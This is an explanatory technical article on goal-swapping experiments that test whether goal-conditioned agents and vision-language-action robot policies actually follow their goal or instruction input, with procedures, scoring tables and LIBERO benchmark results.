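# Counterfactual goal swapping: testing whether a goal-conditioned policy obeys its goal input

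## Goal-conditioned policies and why success alone does not show that they use the goal

A goal-conditioned policy is a trained agent that receives its goal as an input. An ordinary agent in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) has a single objective fixed by the reward function, but a goal-conditioned agent can be given a different one on each run, such as moving to a certain position, making the table look like a photograph, or putting the bowl on the stove. The usual notation is π(a | s, g), the probability that the policy π takes action a in state s when the goal is g. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also calls this a "universal policy".

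A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs, but it may not use both. A neural network's output can depend very little on one of its inputs, and if the state alone is enough to identify the task, the agent will still reach the goal. Goal swapping tests whether the policy uses the goal. The experimenter gives the trained agent a different goal, keeps the environment, starting state and network weights the same, and observes what the agent does.

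### Forms of goal

The simplest case is a point moving on a plane. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a toy environment. The state s and the goal g are both pairs of coordinates, and the best policy moves along g − s, at most one unit per step in each dimension. The formula shows that the direction of movement depends on the goal. A network that has learned the same behaviour has no such explicit formula to inspect.

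Most goals specify only part of the state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) pairs every goal g with a predicate f_g that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. When its robot arm pushes a box, g is the box's target position, and f_g(s) = 1 if the box lies within a tolerance ε of that position, wherever the arm ends up. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for goal-reaching agents, instead uses a complete state as the goal. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026), the goal input contains a reference state and a list of the coordinates that count, so the user can ask the same agent to put a cube in a given position, with or without a given orientation.

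A goal can also be a picture or a sentence. Octo, a robot policy, accepts either, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups sentences with other constraints that a state either meets or does not. The simplest form is a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the goal. *ACTRCE* (2019) compared sentences with a baseline that used these codes. The code has no internal structure, so it can't help an agent with a goal outside its training set.

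### Relabelled goals and labelled demonstrations

There are two common ways to train a goal-conditioned policy, and they put different amounts of pressure on it to use g.

In reinforcement learning, the obvious reward is −1 at every step until the agent achieves the goal. But an untrained agent in a large environment almost never achieves it, so every reward is −1 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues show this with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a random target row. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits. To address this, they relabel episodes. When an episode with goal g ends in some other state s_T, they store it once with g, as a failure, and again with a goal that s_T satisfies, as a success. With this addition, the same algorithm solved rows of up to 50 bits. Relabeling is valid because the goal influences the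 agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them.

Relabelling is easy to confuse with goal swapping, but it changes the goal after the agent has acted, to fit what the agent did. A goal swap changes the goal before the agent acts.

Relabelling also helps by placing the same state and action in the training data under several goals with different rewards, so an estimate of future reward that left out g would be wrong for some of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized both the object's position and the target, which stops the agent from guessing one from the other. But g can still be redundant if an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings in which each starting state leads to only one outcome, because the relabelled goals then follow from the state.

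The other method is imitation. People steer the robot through a task, someone attaches an instruction to each recording, and training adjusts the policy to match the demonstrator's actions, given the camera images and the instruction. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 demonstrations per task. The training loss has no separate term for using the instruction. Each recording has one instruction, the one its demonstrator was following, and if the scene already determines the next action, a policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

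### Two rooms

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a hallway with a room at each end. Its goal input is one word, "left" or "right". In every training episode, the floor is red when the goal is "left" and blue when it is "right".

One agent, the goal reader, goes in the direction given by the word. Another, the floor reader, ignores the word and goes left on a red floor and right on a blue one.

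| Floor | Goal input | Pairing occurred in training | Goal reader goes | Floor reader goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | left | yes | left | left |
| blue | right | yes | right | right |
| red | right | no | right | left |
| blue | left | no | left | right |

In the first two rows, both agents succeed every time. More episodes of the same kind would not tell them apart, because both would succeed in those too. In the last two rows, the goal reader scores 100% and the floor reader 0%.

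A success rate is an average over pairs of starting state and goal. In their formal objective, Yang and colleagues draw the goal from p(g) and the starting state from μ(s₀) independently, so any goal can occur in any scene. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a joint distribution p(s₀, g), which allows the two to be correlated. Suppose the starting state fully determines the goal, so that g = h(s₀) for some function h. (In the hallway, h maps red to left and blue to right.) Then for any policy π(a | s, g), the policy π′(a | s) = π(a | s, h(s)) has no goal input but acts identically in every episode, as long as the scene stays recognizable while the agent moves. Neither a success rate nor a training loss under p can distinguish π from π′, so the training data don't determine which of the two a network will learn.

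A partial correlation between floor and goal is almost as misleading. If 95% of test episodes use the trained pairings and 5% reverse them, a policy that reads the floor instead of the goal scores 95% and can be mistaken for a good agent that makes occasional errors.

The original goal is the one that belongs to the scene in training or in an unswapped reference run, such as "left" on the red floor in the hallway example. The new goal is whatever the experimenter replaces it with. It must be valid, meaning that it is well formed for the input and that the agent's body and surroundings allow the agent to achieve it from the given starting state. "Upstairs" is not valid in a hallway without stairs, and "right" is not valid if the right-hand door is locked. If the agent failed at either, we would learn nothing about whether it obeys its goal input. A valid goal may still be unfamiliar, meaning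 that the agent has never learned to achieve it in any scene, which complicates the test a good deal.

Default behaviour is what the agent does when the goal input is blank or meaningless. The floor reader does the same thing under every other goal input. The goal reader also has a default, because it still has to do something when given an empty string. It might always turn left, for example, and that would not be a flaw.

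Ordinary evaluations leave the first two rows less often than one would hope. Park and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning goal-reaching from recorded data often borrowed environments with a single built-in task, then tested its multi-goal policies only on that task's original goal. Their benchmark has five pairs of starting state and goal per task.

### What an editable goal is worth

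An explicit goal input is attractive to anyone who supervises an agent because the objective is in a known place, often in plain words. A supervisor can read it to learn what the agent is about to do, and can overwrite it to make the agent do something else. Vélez García and colleagues advertise that their method lets an operator change what counts as success without collecting new data, redefining rewards or training another model.

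All of this depends on the policy obeying its goal input. If the floor reader is on a red floor with the goal "right", the log will show "right" while the agent walks left. A supervisor who trusts that log is worse off than one who has no log. People overwrite a goal when they no longer want the usual behaviour, which creates the pairings of situation and goal that training is most likely to have left out. The fault can therefore stay hidden through months of normal use, until somebody tries to redirect the agent.

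Nor is it enough that the agent reacts in some way. A robot that hesitates and drops the bowl when its instruction changes is sensitive to the goal input, but it has not obeyed. (An obedient robot can of course still be a dangerous one. It may fetch the right cup and break everything on the way.)

### Robot policies and the LIBERO suites

Most recent swap experiments use robots whose goal input is a sentence. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on robot demonstrations. The model that *OpenVLA* (2024) presents takes an image and a sentence and outputs seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one to open or close it. The developers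 divided each number's range into 256 bins and trained the network to imitate a large set of labelled demonstrations by predicting the demonstrator's bin, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Four such policies matter here:

- OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot episodes; its weights are public, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as the backbone of numerous later systems.
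- OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned OpenVLA from Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, which puts out a block of continuous actions in one pass, where the original produces one action token by token.
- π0 joins a vision-language model to a component that generates continuous movements by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action over several steps, as *π0* (2024) explains.
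- π0.5 is a later VLA that *π0.5* (2025) presents as a model with open-world generalization.

The usual test bed is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction. Liu and colleagues built it to study robots that learn one task after another, but VLA researchers mostly train on all ten tasks of a suite together and report the success rate. A program checks predicates such as In(A, B), which means "A is in B", and ends the run as a success when all of them hold.

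Four suites of ten tasks each are in common use. The success rates below come from Kim and colleagues, who took the π0 figures from earlier work.

| Suite | What the tasks share | What differs between tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | the objects and their arrangement | the goal | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | the kind of task: pick up an object and place it | the target object and the layout around it | 98.4% | 98.8% |
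| LIBERO-Spatial | the goal (a bowl onto a plate) and the set of objects | the placement of the bowls | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | long tasks with several steps | objects and skills | 94.5% | 85.2% |

The scores are similar, but they are not equally good evidence that the policy uses the instruction. Ordinary evaluation on LIBERO-Goal is already close to a swap test, because one scene supports ten goals and, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the instruction is the only cue to the task. Kim and colleagues ran each task 50 times, so a policy that ignored the instruction and carried out one task per run could average no more than 10%. A score of 97.9% on this suite therefore shows that the instruction steers the robot, at least among the ten goals it has trained on.

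In LIBERO-Object, each target has its own arrangement of other objects around it, so the layout predicts the task, as Xie and Alanwar observe. A robot could therefore score 98.4% either by following the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" or by recognizing the layout. LIBERO-Spatial has two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the target by its location. But each task also has its own initial placement, and Xie and Alanwar count the instruction as redundant there too. On LIBERO-Long, the original OpenVLA finished only 53.7% of its runs even with the correct instruction, so many of its failures after a swap would not be evidence of whether it obeys the instruction.

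Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in their own experiments with much smaller policies, where embeddings of the full task descriptions did no better than embeddings of bare task IDs. Those policies seem to have used the description as a task label at most.

Experiments on a real robot also show directly that a capable VLA can ignore its instruction. Kim and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on a two-armed robot with several cameras and gave it tasks such as scooping one of three ingredients into a bowl. They found that policies could rely on accidental regularities in the images instead of the command. To prevent this, they added FiLM, a component that feeds the instruction into the visual processing. Without it, the robot approached the named target 33% of the time, no better than choosing among the three at random. Their LIBERO policies, which scored above 94%, did not use FiLM.

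## Changing the goal and nothing else

OpenVLA-OFT clearly failed to follow its instruction on the two-armed robot, because the robot kept approaching the wrong ingredient. This failure is much harder to spot when the scene suggests a single task and the robot performs it well. Swapping the goal can expose it if nothing else changes.

### The procedure

In a simulator, a swap takes six steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that the agent learns nothing between runs.
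2. Save a starting state s₀, with the position and velocity of everything in the scene, and the seeds of the random number generators.
3. Run the agent with the original goal g and record what it does.
4. Restore s₀ and the seeds, and clear whatever the agent has stored from the first run, such as remembered images or queued actions.
5. Run the agent with the new goal g′.
6. Compare the two recordings, then repeat from many other starting states.

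Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, used a paired design of this kind on six robot policies in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. They took 200 stored starting states, 20 from each task's file, let the objects settle for ten steps, and confirmed that no task was already complete. For a given starting state, they changed only the instruction between conditions and kept the fixture positions and the policy's random noise the same. In one condition, the goal swap proper, the policy received the instruction for another task in the same scene.

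The seeds matter because a policy such as π0 generates its actions from random noise, so it can behave differently on two runs with the same goal. Sharing the noise removes that difference at the first step. Once the two runs diverge, the agent sees different images in each, and a shared seed no longer removes the effect of chance, which is one reason to use many starting states. A simple check is to run g twice from the same snapshot. In a deterministic simulator the two recordings should be identical, and if they aren't, something other than the goal is changing. A physical robot has no snapshot to restore, so people have to put the objects back by hand and accept small differences.

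### Setting a goal and observing one

Write S₀ for the starting state, G for the goal input and B for the agent's behaviour. The experiment compares

P(B | S₀ = s, do(G = g)) with P(B | S₀ = s, do(G = g′)).

The notation do(·) comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the value, overriding whatever normally determines it. *Do-JEPA* (2026), on models that predict the effects of actions, uses do(a) to mean setting an action from a saved state, without the calculus that usually accompanies the notation. That use is enough here.

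Ordinary episodes give P(B | G = g) instead, and this can be a very different quantity. In the hallway example, the floor reader's behaviour correlates perfectly with a goal input that it never uses, because the floor colour determines both the goal and the path. The intervention breaks the link between floor and goal:

- P(left | G = left) = 1 for the goal reader and 1 for the floor reader.
- P(left | S₀ = red, do(G = right)) = 0 for the goal reader and 1 for the floor reader.

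The hallway records contain no episode with a red floor and the goal "right", so we can't compare the two goals on a red floor using ordinary episodes alone. Even when records include a few such episodes, someone usually had a reason for giving the unusual goal, and the scene may differ in other ways for the same reason.

A related problem affects algorithms that learn from recordings by estimating which action people or agents took, given the state and the goal they later reached. Malenica and Murphy (2023), in *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, found that such algorithms can learn poor policies when the data have certain causal structures, and they worry most about healthcare, where unmeasured factors often influence the data.

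*EVOKE* (2026), on training language-model agents, defines a goal intervention as replacing g with g′ while keeping the state, visible history and available actions fixed. If the preferred actions under g and g′ differ, no rule based on the context alone can rank the actions correctly for both goals. If the same actions serve both goals, such a rule can pass the test, so a useful pair of goals needs different preferred actions.

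### How the old goal gets back in

Many simulators draw the target in the scene. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) uses a puck-pushing task with a green target in the rendered image, which is harmless because the agent receives positions and velocities, not images. But if an agent has a camera and the experimenter changes the goal input without moving the marker, the agent receives two conflicting goal signals, and walking to the marker is not really disobedience. Hiding the marker in both runs removes the conflict, though an agent that always trained with a marker then sees an unfamiliar image. Moving the marker with the goal is also reasonable if the result is reported as a test of the input and marker together.

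A layout that merely predicts the old goal, as in LIBERO-Object, should stay unchanged, because the swap tests whether the agent follows the layout instead of the new goal.

The agent's own pose can also carry information about the old goal, especially if the goal is swapped mid-task. *DeRail* (2026) tests robots on such swaps. Every episode starts from the same LIBERO-Goal state, the robot follows one instruction for a fixed number of steps, and then a second instruction replaces it. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs, and an episode succeeds only if the robot completes the second task. By the time of the switch, the gripper may already be closing on the wrong object. *Causeway* (2026) finds that as OpenVLA-OFT works on the first task, there are generally fewer other tasks whose demonstrations contain anything like the robot's current state. In some "committed" states, the robot can reliably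 act on only one instruction. For example, a closed gripper doesn't match any stage of a demonstration in which the gripper is open. Failure to switch from such a state is weak evidence that the robot ignores its instruction. A clean test therefore swaps the goal at the start of the episode, before the agent has done anything toward the old one.

Agents often receive quantities that another program computes from the goal, such as the remaining distance or the next waypoint. If the experimenter overwrites g but leaves a cached waypoint in place, the agent still gets directions to the old goal. The experimenter has to recompute these inputs from g′ unless they want to separate the inputs' effects, as Swaminathan and colleagues did.

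The remaining hazard is a mismatch between the success predicate and the goal the network receives. Suppose the floor is red and the new goal is "right", but the predicate still checks for the left-hand room. The goal reader then scores 0% and the floor reader 100%, when the scores should be reversed. If instead the predicate is updated but a bug keeps the new goal from reaching the network, a perfectly obedient agent looks disobedient. Checking both goals in every run catches either mistake, and swap scoring builds on these checks.

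### One step or a whole episode

The experimenter can limit a swap to a single decision by giving the network the same state twice, once with g and once with g′, and comparing the two actions before the agent carries out either. Only the goal differs, so any difference between the actions comes from the goal input. The test also takes little enough compute to repeat at thousands of states.

But the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Two goals behind the same door require the same first move, so an obedient agent may show no difference. And a large difference may not move the agent toward the new goal.

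It helps to predict which swaps should change the action. Swaminathan and colleagues tested this with a point moving through a maze. They replaced the final goal with the midpoint of a shortest route to it, which should leave the first move nearly unchanged, and compared this with an off-route target at the same distance from the start. For 20,000 pairs of start and goal on each of three policies, they measured the cosine between the actions for the substitute and the final goal (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The average was 0.789 for the midpoint and −0.072 for the off-route target. Finding that the action changes mainly for the swaps that should change it is much better evidence than finding only that it changes.

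A whole-episode swap lets the agent act on the new goal until it succeeds or runs out of time. It measures where the agent ends up, which is what a supervisor cares about. It's less exact about causes along the way, because after the first divergence the agent responds to different surroundings as well as to a different goal. An early change can also disappear. A robot may reach slightly towards the milk, see the familiar arrangement of objects, and go back to the ketchup. A single-step test would find a clear effect, but the episode would end as it would have without the swap. When the agent reaches neither goal, the episode alone doesn't show whether it tried.

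### Reversing the direction in a trained agent

One of the smaller experiments by Swaminathan and colleagues is a good case to work through, because it isolates one part of the goal input. Their agents learn an encoder ψ that turns a position into 64 numbers, in such a way that distances between these codes roughly reflect the length of the route. If q(s) is the current position of whatever has to reach the goal (the robot in the maze, the puck in the pushing task), the agent computes

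v = ψ(g) − ψ(q(s)), r = ‖v‖, d = v / r.

The acting network then receives the physical state s, the direction d and the distance r in place of the goal's raw coordinates.

The intervention changed only d, leaving the trained networks fixed. The robot in the maze has forward thrust and steering but can't slide sideways. Each condition had 504 runs, covering every combination of three policies, 42 start-goal pairs and four initial headings. The robot reached the goal in 45.8% of runs with the correct direction and 0.2% (one run) with the direction reversed. Success also fell substantially when d was the direction of a wrong goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one, or all zeros.

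So the network uses the direction, and the effect is very clear. But this is not enough to show that the network obeys a new goal, for two reasons.

The experiment left the distance input unchanged, so a changed distance can't explain the fall in success. But the network then received combinations of direction and distance that may not correspond to any place. If the original goal is ten units ahead and the wrong goal is two units to the left, the altered input describes a point ten units to the left, which might be inside a wall. A reversed direction may not point at a real position either, since ψ doesn't have to place one there. The zero direction is even more unusual, because in training it would accompany a distance of zero. A full swap, do(G = g′), changes both the direction d and the distance r, while the experiment is closer to do(D = d′) with r held at its old value.

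The other reason is that the scoring stayed the same, so success still meant reaching the original goal. The fall from 45.8% to 0.2% shows that the robot stopped going there, but a robot that drove to the wrong goal and one that drove into a wall would both count as failures. Counting arrivals at the wrong goal as well would have separated these cases in the wrong-goal condition.

The puck-pushing experiment partly makes up for this. Each of three policies was tested on 128 groups of four cases, in which the puck and target stayed fixed and the robot started on a different side each time. The success rate was 35.9% with the correct direction and 2.9% with the reversed one, but the robot still touched the puck frequently when the direction was reversed. If the unusual input had simply broken the network, the robot would probably have had trouble reaching the puck. Evidently it could still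 approach the puck but had lost the part of the skill that depends on the goal, which is knowing where to push. Frequent contact doesn't show whether the puck tended to move away from the target, as it would if the policy followed the reversed direction.

### Sensitivity without obedience

With the predicate f from the previous section, where f_g′ = 1 means that the agent has achieved g′, we can write obedience as a difference between two interventions:

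P(f_g′ = 1 | s, do(G = g′)) − P(f_g′ = 1 | s, do(G = g)).

Obedience is how much more often the agent achieves the new goal when it receives that goal than when it receives the original one. In the hallway, obedience is 1 for the goal reader and 0 for the floor reader. Sensitivity requires only that the goal input changes the agent's actions or something inside its network. Every obedient agent is sensitive to its goal, at least if the two goals need different behaviour, but a sensitive agent may have an obedience of zero.

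Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured both in the same robot policies. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, along with FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are also trained to predict future video. Each LIBERO-Object scene contained six objects, all of which had occurred in training. The original instruction told the robot to put one of them in the basket. They then replaced that object's name with the name of another visible, reachable object, such as milk in place of ketchup. They ran the same test on a real robot with six scenes. In the table, "went for" means that the robot made a committed approach to the object or tried to handle it.

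| Policy | Setting | Went for original target | Went for new target | Completed original goal | Completed new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
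| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |

The same kinds of policy score above 98% on LIBERO-Object with the usual instructions. After the swap, they mostly carried out the old task and did it well.

The wording of the instruction does affect these policies, even though the name of the object almost never determines which object they pick up. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7. Scoring against the original task is right here because a random sentence sets no valid new goal.

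A single-step comparison showed the same pattern. For each model, they recorded one successful episode with the original instruction, then recomputed the actions under other instructions at every point where the policy had planned new ones. They held the images, robot state, history and random noise fixed and didn't execute the alternatives. Naming another visible object changed the predicted actions, but a random sentence, which contains no goal to obey, generally changed them more. The size of the change is therefore a bad measure of obedience. One episode per model is a small sample, and all its states lie on the way to the original object, where changing course may already be difficult.

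Jiang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to identify the object named in the current instruction. The probe was almost perfectly accurate on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO-Object or real-robot data. I consider this weak evidence of understanding.

The probe read the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, and only the object's name varied between instructions. The result does rule out the explanation that the network loses the name before it can use it. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 then grasped. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the attention caused the mistake.

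Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, measured the effect of a goal swap using only a policy's internal activations. They had fitted linear probes to the activations of π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal to predict how close an episode was to success. The prediction target was 0 throughout failed episodes and rose to 1 at the end of successful ones. To test whether a probe's score depended on the instruction, they kept the image fixed, swapped the instruction and recomputed the score for 14,080 pairs.

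The control, which any swap experiment could copy, was a probe on the vision encoder alone. This encoder never receives the instruction, so a swap should not affect it, and its features and the probe's score changed by exactly zero on all 14,080 pairs. Any change elsewhere therefore came through the language input. In the part of the network that combines image and text, both the features and the score changed. But the original goal scored higher than the swapped one in only 53.7% of pairs, with an average advantage of 0.12. The average advantage was −0.08 for a probe with another random seed and −0.02 for one on a different layer.

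The averages combine large, opposite effects. The original goal scored higher in 90.8% of pairs for putting the wine bottle on the rack, but in only 9.2% for opening the top drawer. The average shift for the drawer was −1.40, larger in magnitude than the whole range of the prediction target. The probe was probably extrapolating, since an image from halfway through a drawer task had never been paired with the wine bottle instruction. The score also comes from the probe that the researchers fitted, so even consistently higher scores for the original goal would not have shown which task π0.5 carries out.

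## Scoring which goal was achieved

The obvious score for swapped episodes is how often the agent achieves the new goal, but this success rate doesn't by itself show whether the agent follows its goal input. If the agent succeeds in 12% of episodes, then in the rest it may have carried out the original task, carried out a third task it also knows, or reached for the right object and dropped it. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. A high success rate is also ambiguous, because the agent might have done the same task whatever the instruction.

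It's better to check every known goal's success predicate in every episode. This shows whether the policy achieved the new goal, the original goal, another known goal or none of them. Xie and Alanwar judged their LIBERO episodes this way. In a simulator, the check takes almost no extra work because the predicates are already programs.

### Commanded goal against achieved goal

The results fit in a table with a row for each commanded goal and a column for each achieved goal. In an invented example, a kitchen robot has learned to put the bowl on the plate, open the drawer and turn on the stove. It starts from the same 100 states under each command.

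| Commanded goal | Bowl on plate | Drawer open | Stove on | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 90 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Drawer open | 55 | 35 | 0 | 10 |
| Stove on | 80 | 1 | 4 | 15 |

The diagonal contains the ordinary success rates: 90%, 35% and 4%. Going by these, the robot obeys the bowl command very well. But it also puts the bowl on the plate in 80 episodes out of 100 when the command is to turn on the stove. The bowl is apparently what this robot does in this kitchen by default, and most of the 90% would have happened anyway. (A fourth row with a blank command would confirm that.)

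The obedience effect from the previous section corrects for this:

P(g′ achieved | do(g′)) − P(g′ achieved | do(g)).

In the table, this means taking the diagonal cell for g′ and subtracting the cell in the same column for another command.

| New goal g′ | Success rate | Obedience effect against the other two commands |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 90% | 35 points (drawer), 10 points (stove) |
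| Drawer open | 35% | 33 points (bowl), 34 points (stove) |
| Stove on | 4% | 4 points (bowl), 4 points (drawer) |

The drawer command has a mediocre success rate, but it changes the outcome about as much as the bowl command does at best, and over three times as much as the bowl command does when the alternative is the stove. The diagonal average of 43% doesn't show these differences. A robot that always went for the bowl, with the same 90% success, would still average 30%.

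A small effect from commanding the default goal doesn't prove that the policy disobeys. If the robot achieves the bowl goal 80% of the time under the stove command, asking for the bowl can add at most 20 percentage points. Obedience is easiest to measure with goals that the agent rarely achieves unless asked.

Two goals can hold at once, or one can include another, as putting the bowl in the drawer includes opening the drawer. The experimenter can record when each goal's predicate first becomes true and assign the episode to the earliest, or allow several achieved goals per episode, in which case the rows no longer add up to 100. The stopping rule can also affect the score. If only the new goal's predicate ends the run, a robot that has finished the original task keeps moving until the time limit and may complete another goal by accident.

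Existing predicates may also fail to distinguish the goals. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examines the LIBERO task files and finds that all ten goals in LIBERO-Spatial are the single predicate On(bowl, plate). Running the predicates of all ten tasks would therefore give no more information than running one, and the experimenter has to write a separate predicate for the second bowl. LIBERO-Object is easier because every goal has the form In(x, basket), where x can be any object in the scene.

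### How much of a score needs the instruction

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured something narrower, which is how much of a policy's ordinary success depends on the instruction. They ran each LIBERO task i with the training instruction for task i + 5 of the same suite, but kept the scene, starting state and success predicate of task i. A success therefore means that the robot completed the original task although the instruction asked for another one. They call the resulting measure the language share:

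language share = (correct − wrong) / correct,

where "correct" is the success rate with the proper instruction and "wrong" is the success rate on the same original task with the other instruction. Most cells below come from 25 episodes per task, with 10 per task for LIBERO-Long and for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object. Each cell gives the correct rate, the wrong rate and the share.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | Base OpenVLA | π0.5 |
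|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 100.0%, 0.0%: share 100% | 76.0%, 0.0%: share 100% | 97.2%, 0.0%: share 100% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.0%, 96.4%: share 2% | 87.6%, 1.2%: share 99% | 98.0%, 32.0%: share 67% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8%, 74.4%: share 23% | 85.6%, 2.4%: share 97% | 98.8%, 72.4%: share 27% |
| LIBERO-Long | 95.0%, 87.0%: share 8% | 55.0%, 0.0%: share 100% | 95.0%, 58.0%: share 39% |

The same OpenVLA-OFT recipe needs the instruction for all of its success on LIBERO-Goal and for almost none of it on LIBERO-Object. This fits the fact that the scene alone identifies the task on LIBERO-Object but not on LIBERO-Goal. LIBERO-Long resembles LIBERO-Object because eight of its nine scenes have only one task, as *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports. Whether a claim such as "VLAs ignore language" is true can therefore depend on the suite.

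But the suite is only part of the explanation. Base OpenVLA has the same backbone as OpenVLA-OFT and learned from the same demonstrations, yet its share is at least 97% in every suite. Unlike base OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Why the share is an upper bound

The language share is meant to be the part of the score that requires reading the instruction. But a wrong instruction can send the robot somewhere else as well as withhold information.

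Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes with the correct instruction, in 60% with no usable instruction, and in 10% with a wrong one. Only a third of its success depends on the instruction, since (90 − 60) / 90 = 33%. The language share would be higher, at (90 − 10) / 90 = 89%, because the wrong instruction also leads the robot away from a task it could have inferred from the scene. Li and colleagues therefore treat the share as an upper bound.

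Base OpenVLA's shares need particular caution here because rewording the instruction alone lowered its score by 15.6 to 38.0 points. A policy this sensitive to wording may fail under a wrong instruction without responding to its meaning.

The wrong instruction may also describe a goal that can't be achieved in the scene. Li and colleagues checked whether the scene contained the objects and fixtures in the other task's goal. It did for every LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial pair, but four of the ten LIBERO-Object pairs named an absent target. Leaving those four out barely changed the result. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 96.0% of episodes, and base OpenVLA in 2.0%. In LIBERO-Long, none of the pairs was executable, so OpenVLA-OFT's 87.0% is how often it did the scene's usual task when the instruction involved something the scene didn't contain. This shows that it relies on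 the scene, but we can't compute an obedience effect because it had no achievable new goal.

Even the executable pairs in LIBERO-Spatial may not be valid goal swaps. Every pair passes the check because every scene has a bowl and a plate, but the swapped instruction may refer to "the black bowl on the stove" in a scene where neither bowl is on the stove.

### A high share without obedience

The numerator of the language share is an obedience effect for the *original* goal, meaning how much more often the robot achieves that goal when the instruction names it than when it names something else. It doesn't measure how often the robot achieves the new goal. A robot that froze whenever its instruction didn't match the scene would have a language share of 100% even though it never obeyed a swap.

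The kitchen example has a milder version of the problem. The robot turns on the stove in only 4 of 100 episodes when told to, and never does so when given the bowl command, which is the wrong instruction here. The share is still (4 − 0) / 4 = 100%. Dividing by the correct rate makes a weak skill look like a strong dependence on language.

This matters little on LIBERO-Goal, where each of the ten goals serves in turn as the original goal, so OpenVLA-OFT's drop from 100% to 0% is a real obedience effect of 100 points. On LIBERO-Object, the probe scores only the one goal that belongs to each scene.

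The two quantities can be far apart, as they are for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object. Jiang and colleagues, who scored both goals after their swaps, found that π0.5 completed the new goal in only 11.5% of episodes, although its share of 67% suggests that it follows its instruction most of the time. The rate at which π0.5 completed the original task also differed between the two experiments, at 69.5% of swapped episodes in one and 32.0% in the other, which is too large a gap to be chance. Jiang and colleagues swapped in the name of every other object in the scene, whereas Li and colleagues used one wrong instruction per scene, and some of those named absent objects. The choice of wrong instruction therefore probably affects the rate, and differences between the trained models may contribute as well.

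*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports where π0.5 goes when it gives up the original task without doing the new one. The study recorded where the gripper first closed for six VLAs on five pairings of a LIBERO-Object scene with a new request. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went instead to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene. In the current scene, that spot may be empty or hold something else.

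Such a robot uses its instruction, and its language share will be high, but it would still fail to fetch the milk unless the milk was in the usual place. In a commanded-by-achieved table based only on success predicates, these episodes would appear under "none" or some third object, and a reader could easily mistake them for random failures. Recording where the gripper closed makes the pattern visible.

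### Partial credit

A robot that turns towards the right object and fumbles the grasp has responded to the new goal, and the success predicate gives it nothing. Several weaker measures can capture this:

- the first object that the robot approaches with evident commitment, which Jiang and colleagues record separately from success;
- contact with the named object, the "grounding rate" that *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports next to the success rate;
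- the place or object at which the gripper first closes;
- progress through the stages of the task, such as grasping, lifting and placing.

In Jiang and colleagues' real-robot tests, about half of π0.5's attempts at the new target failed, compared with about one in twelve at the original target. Scoring only success would therefore make the policy look even less responsive to the new instruction than it was. The overall conclusion would not change, since π0.5 still went for the wrong object in most runs.

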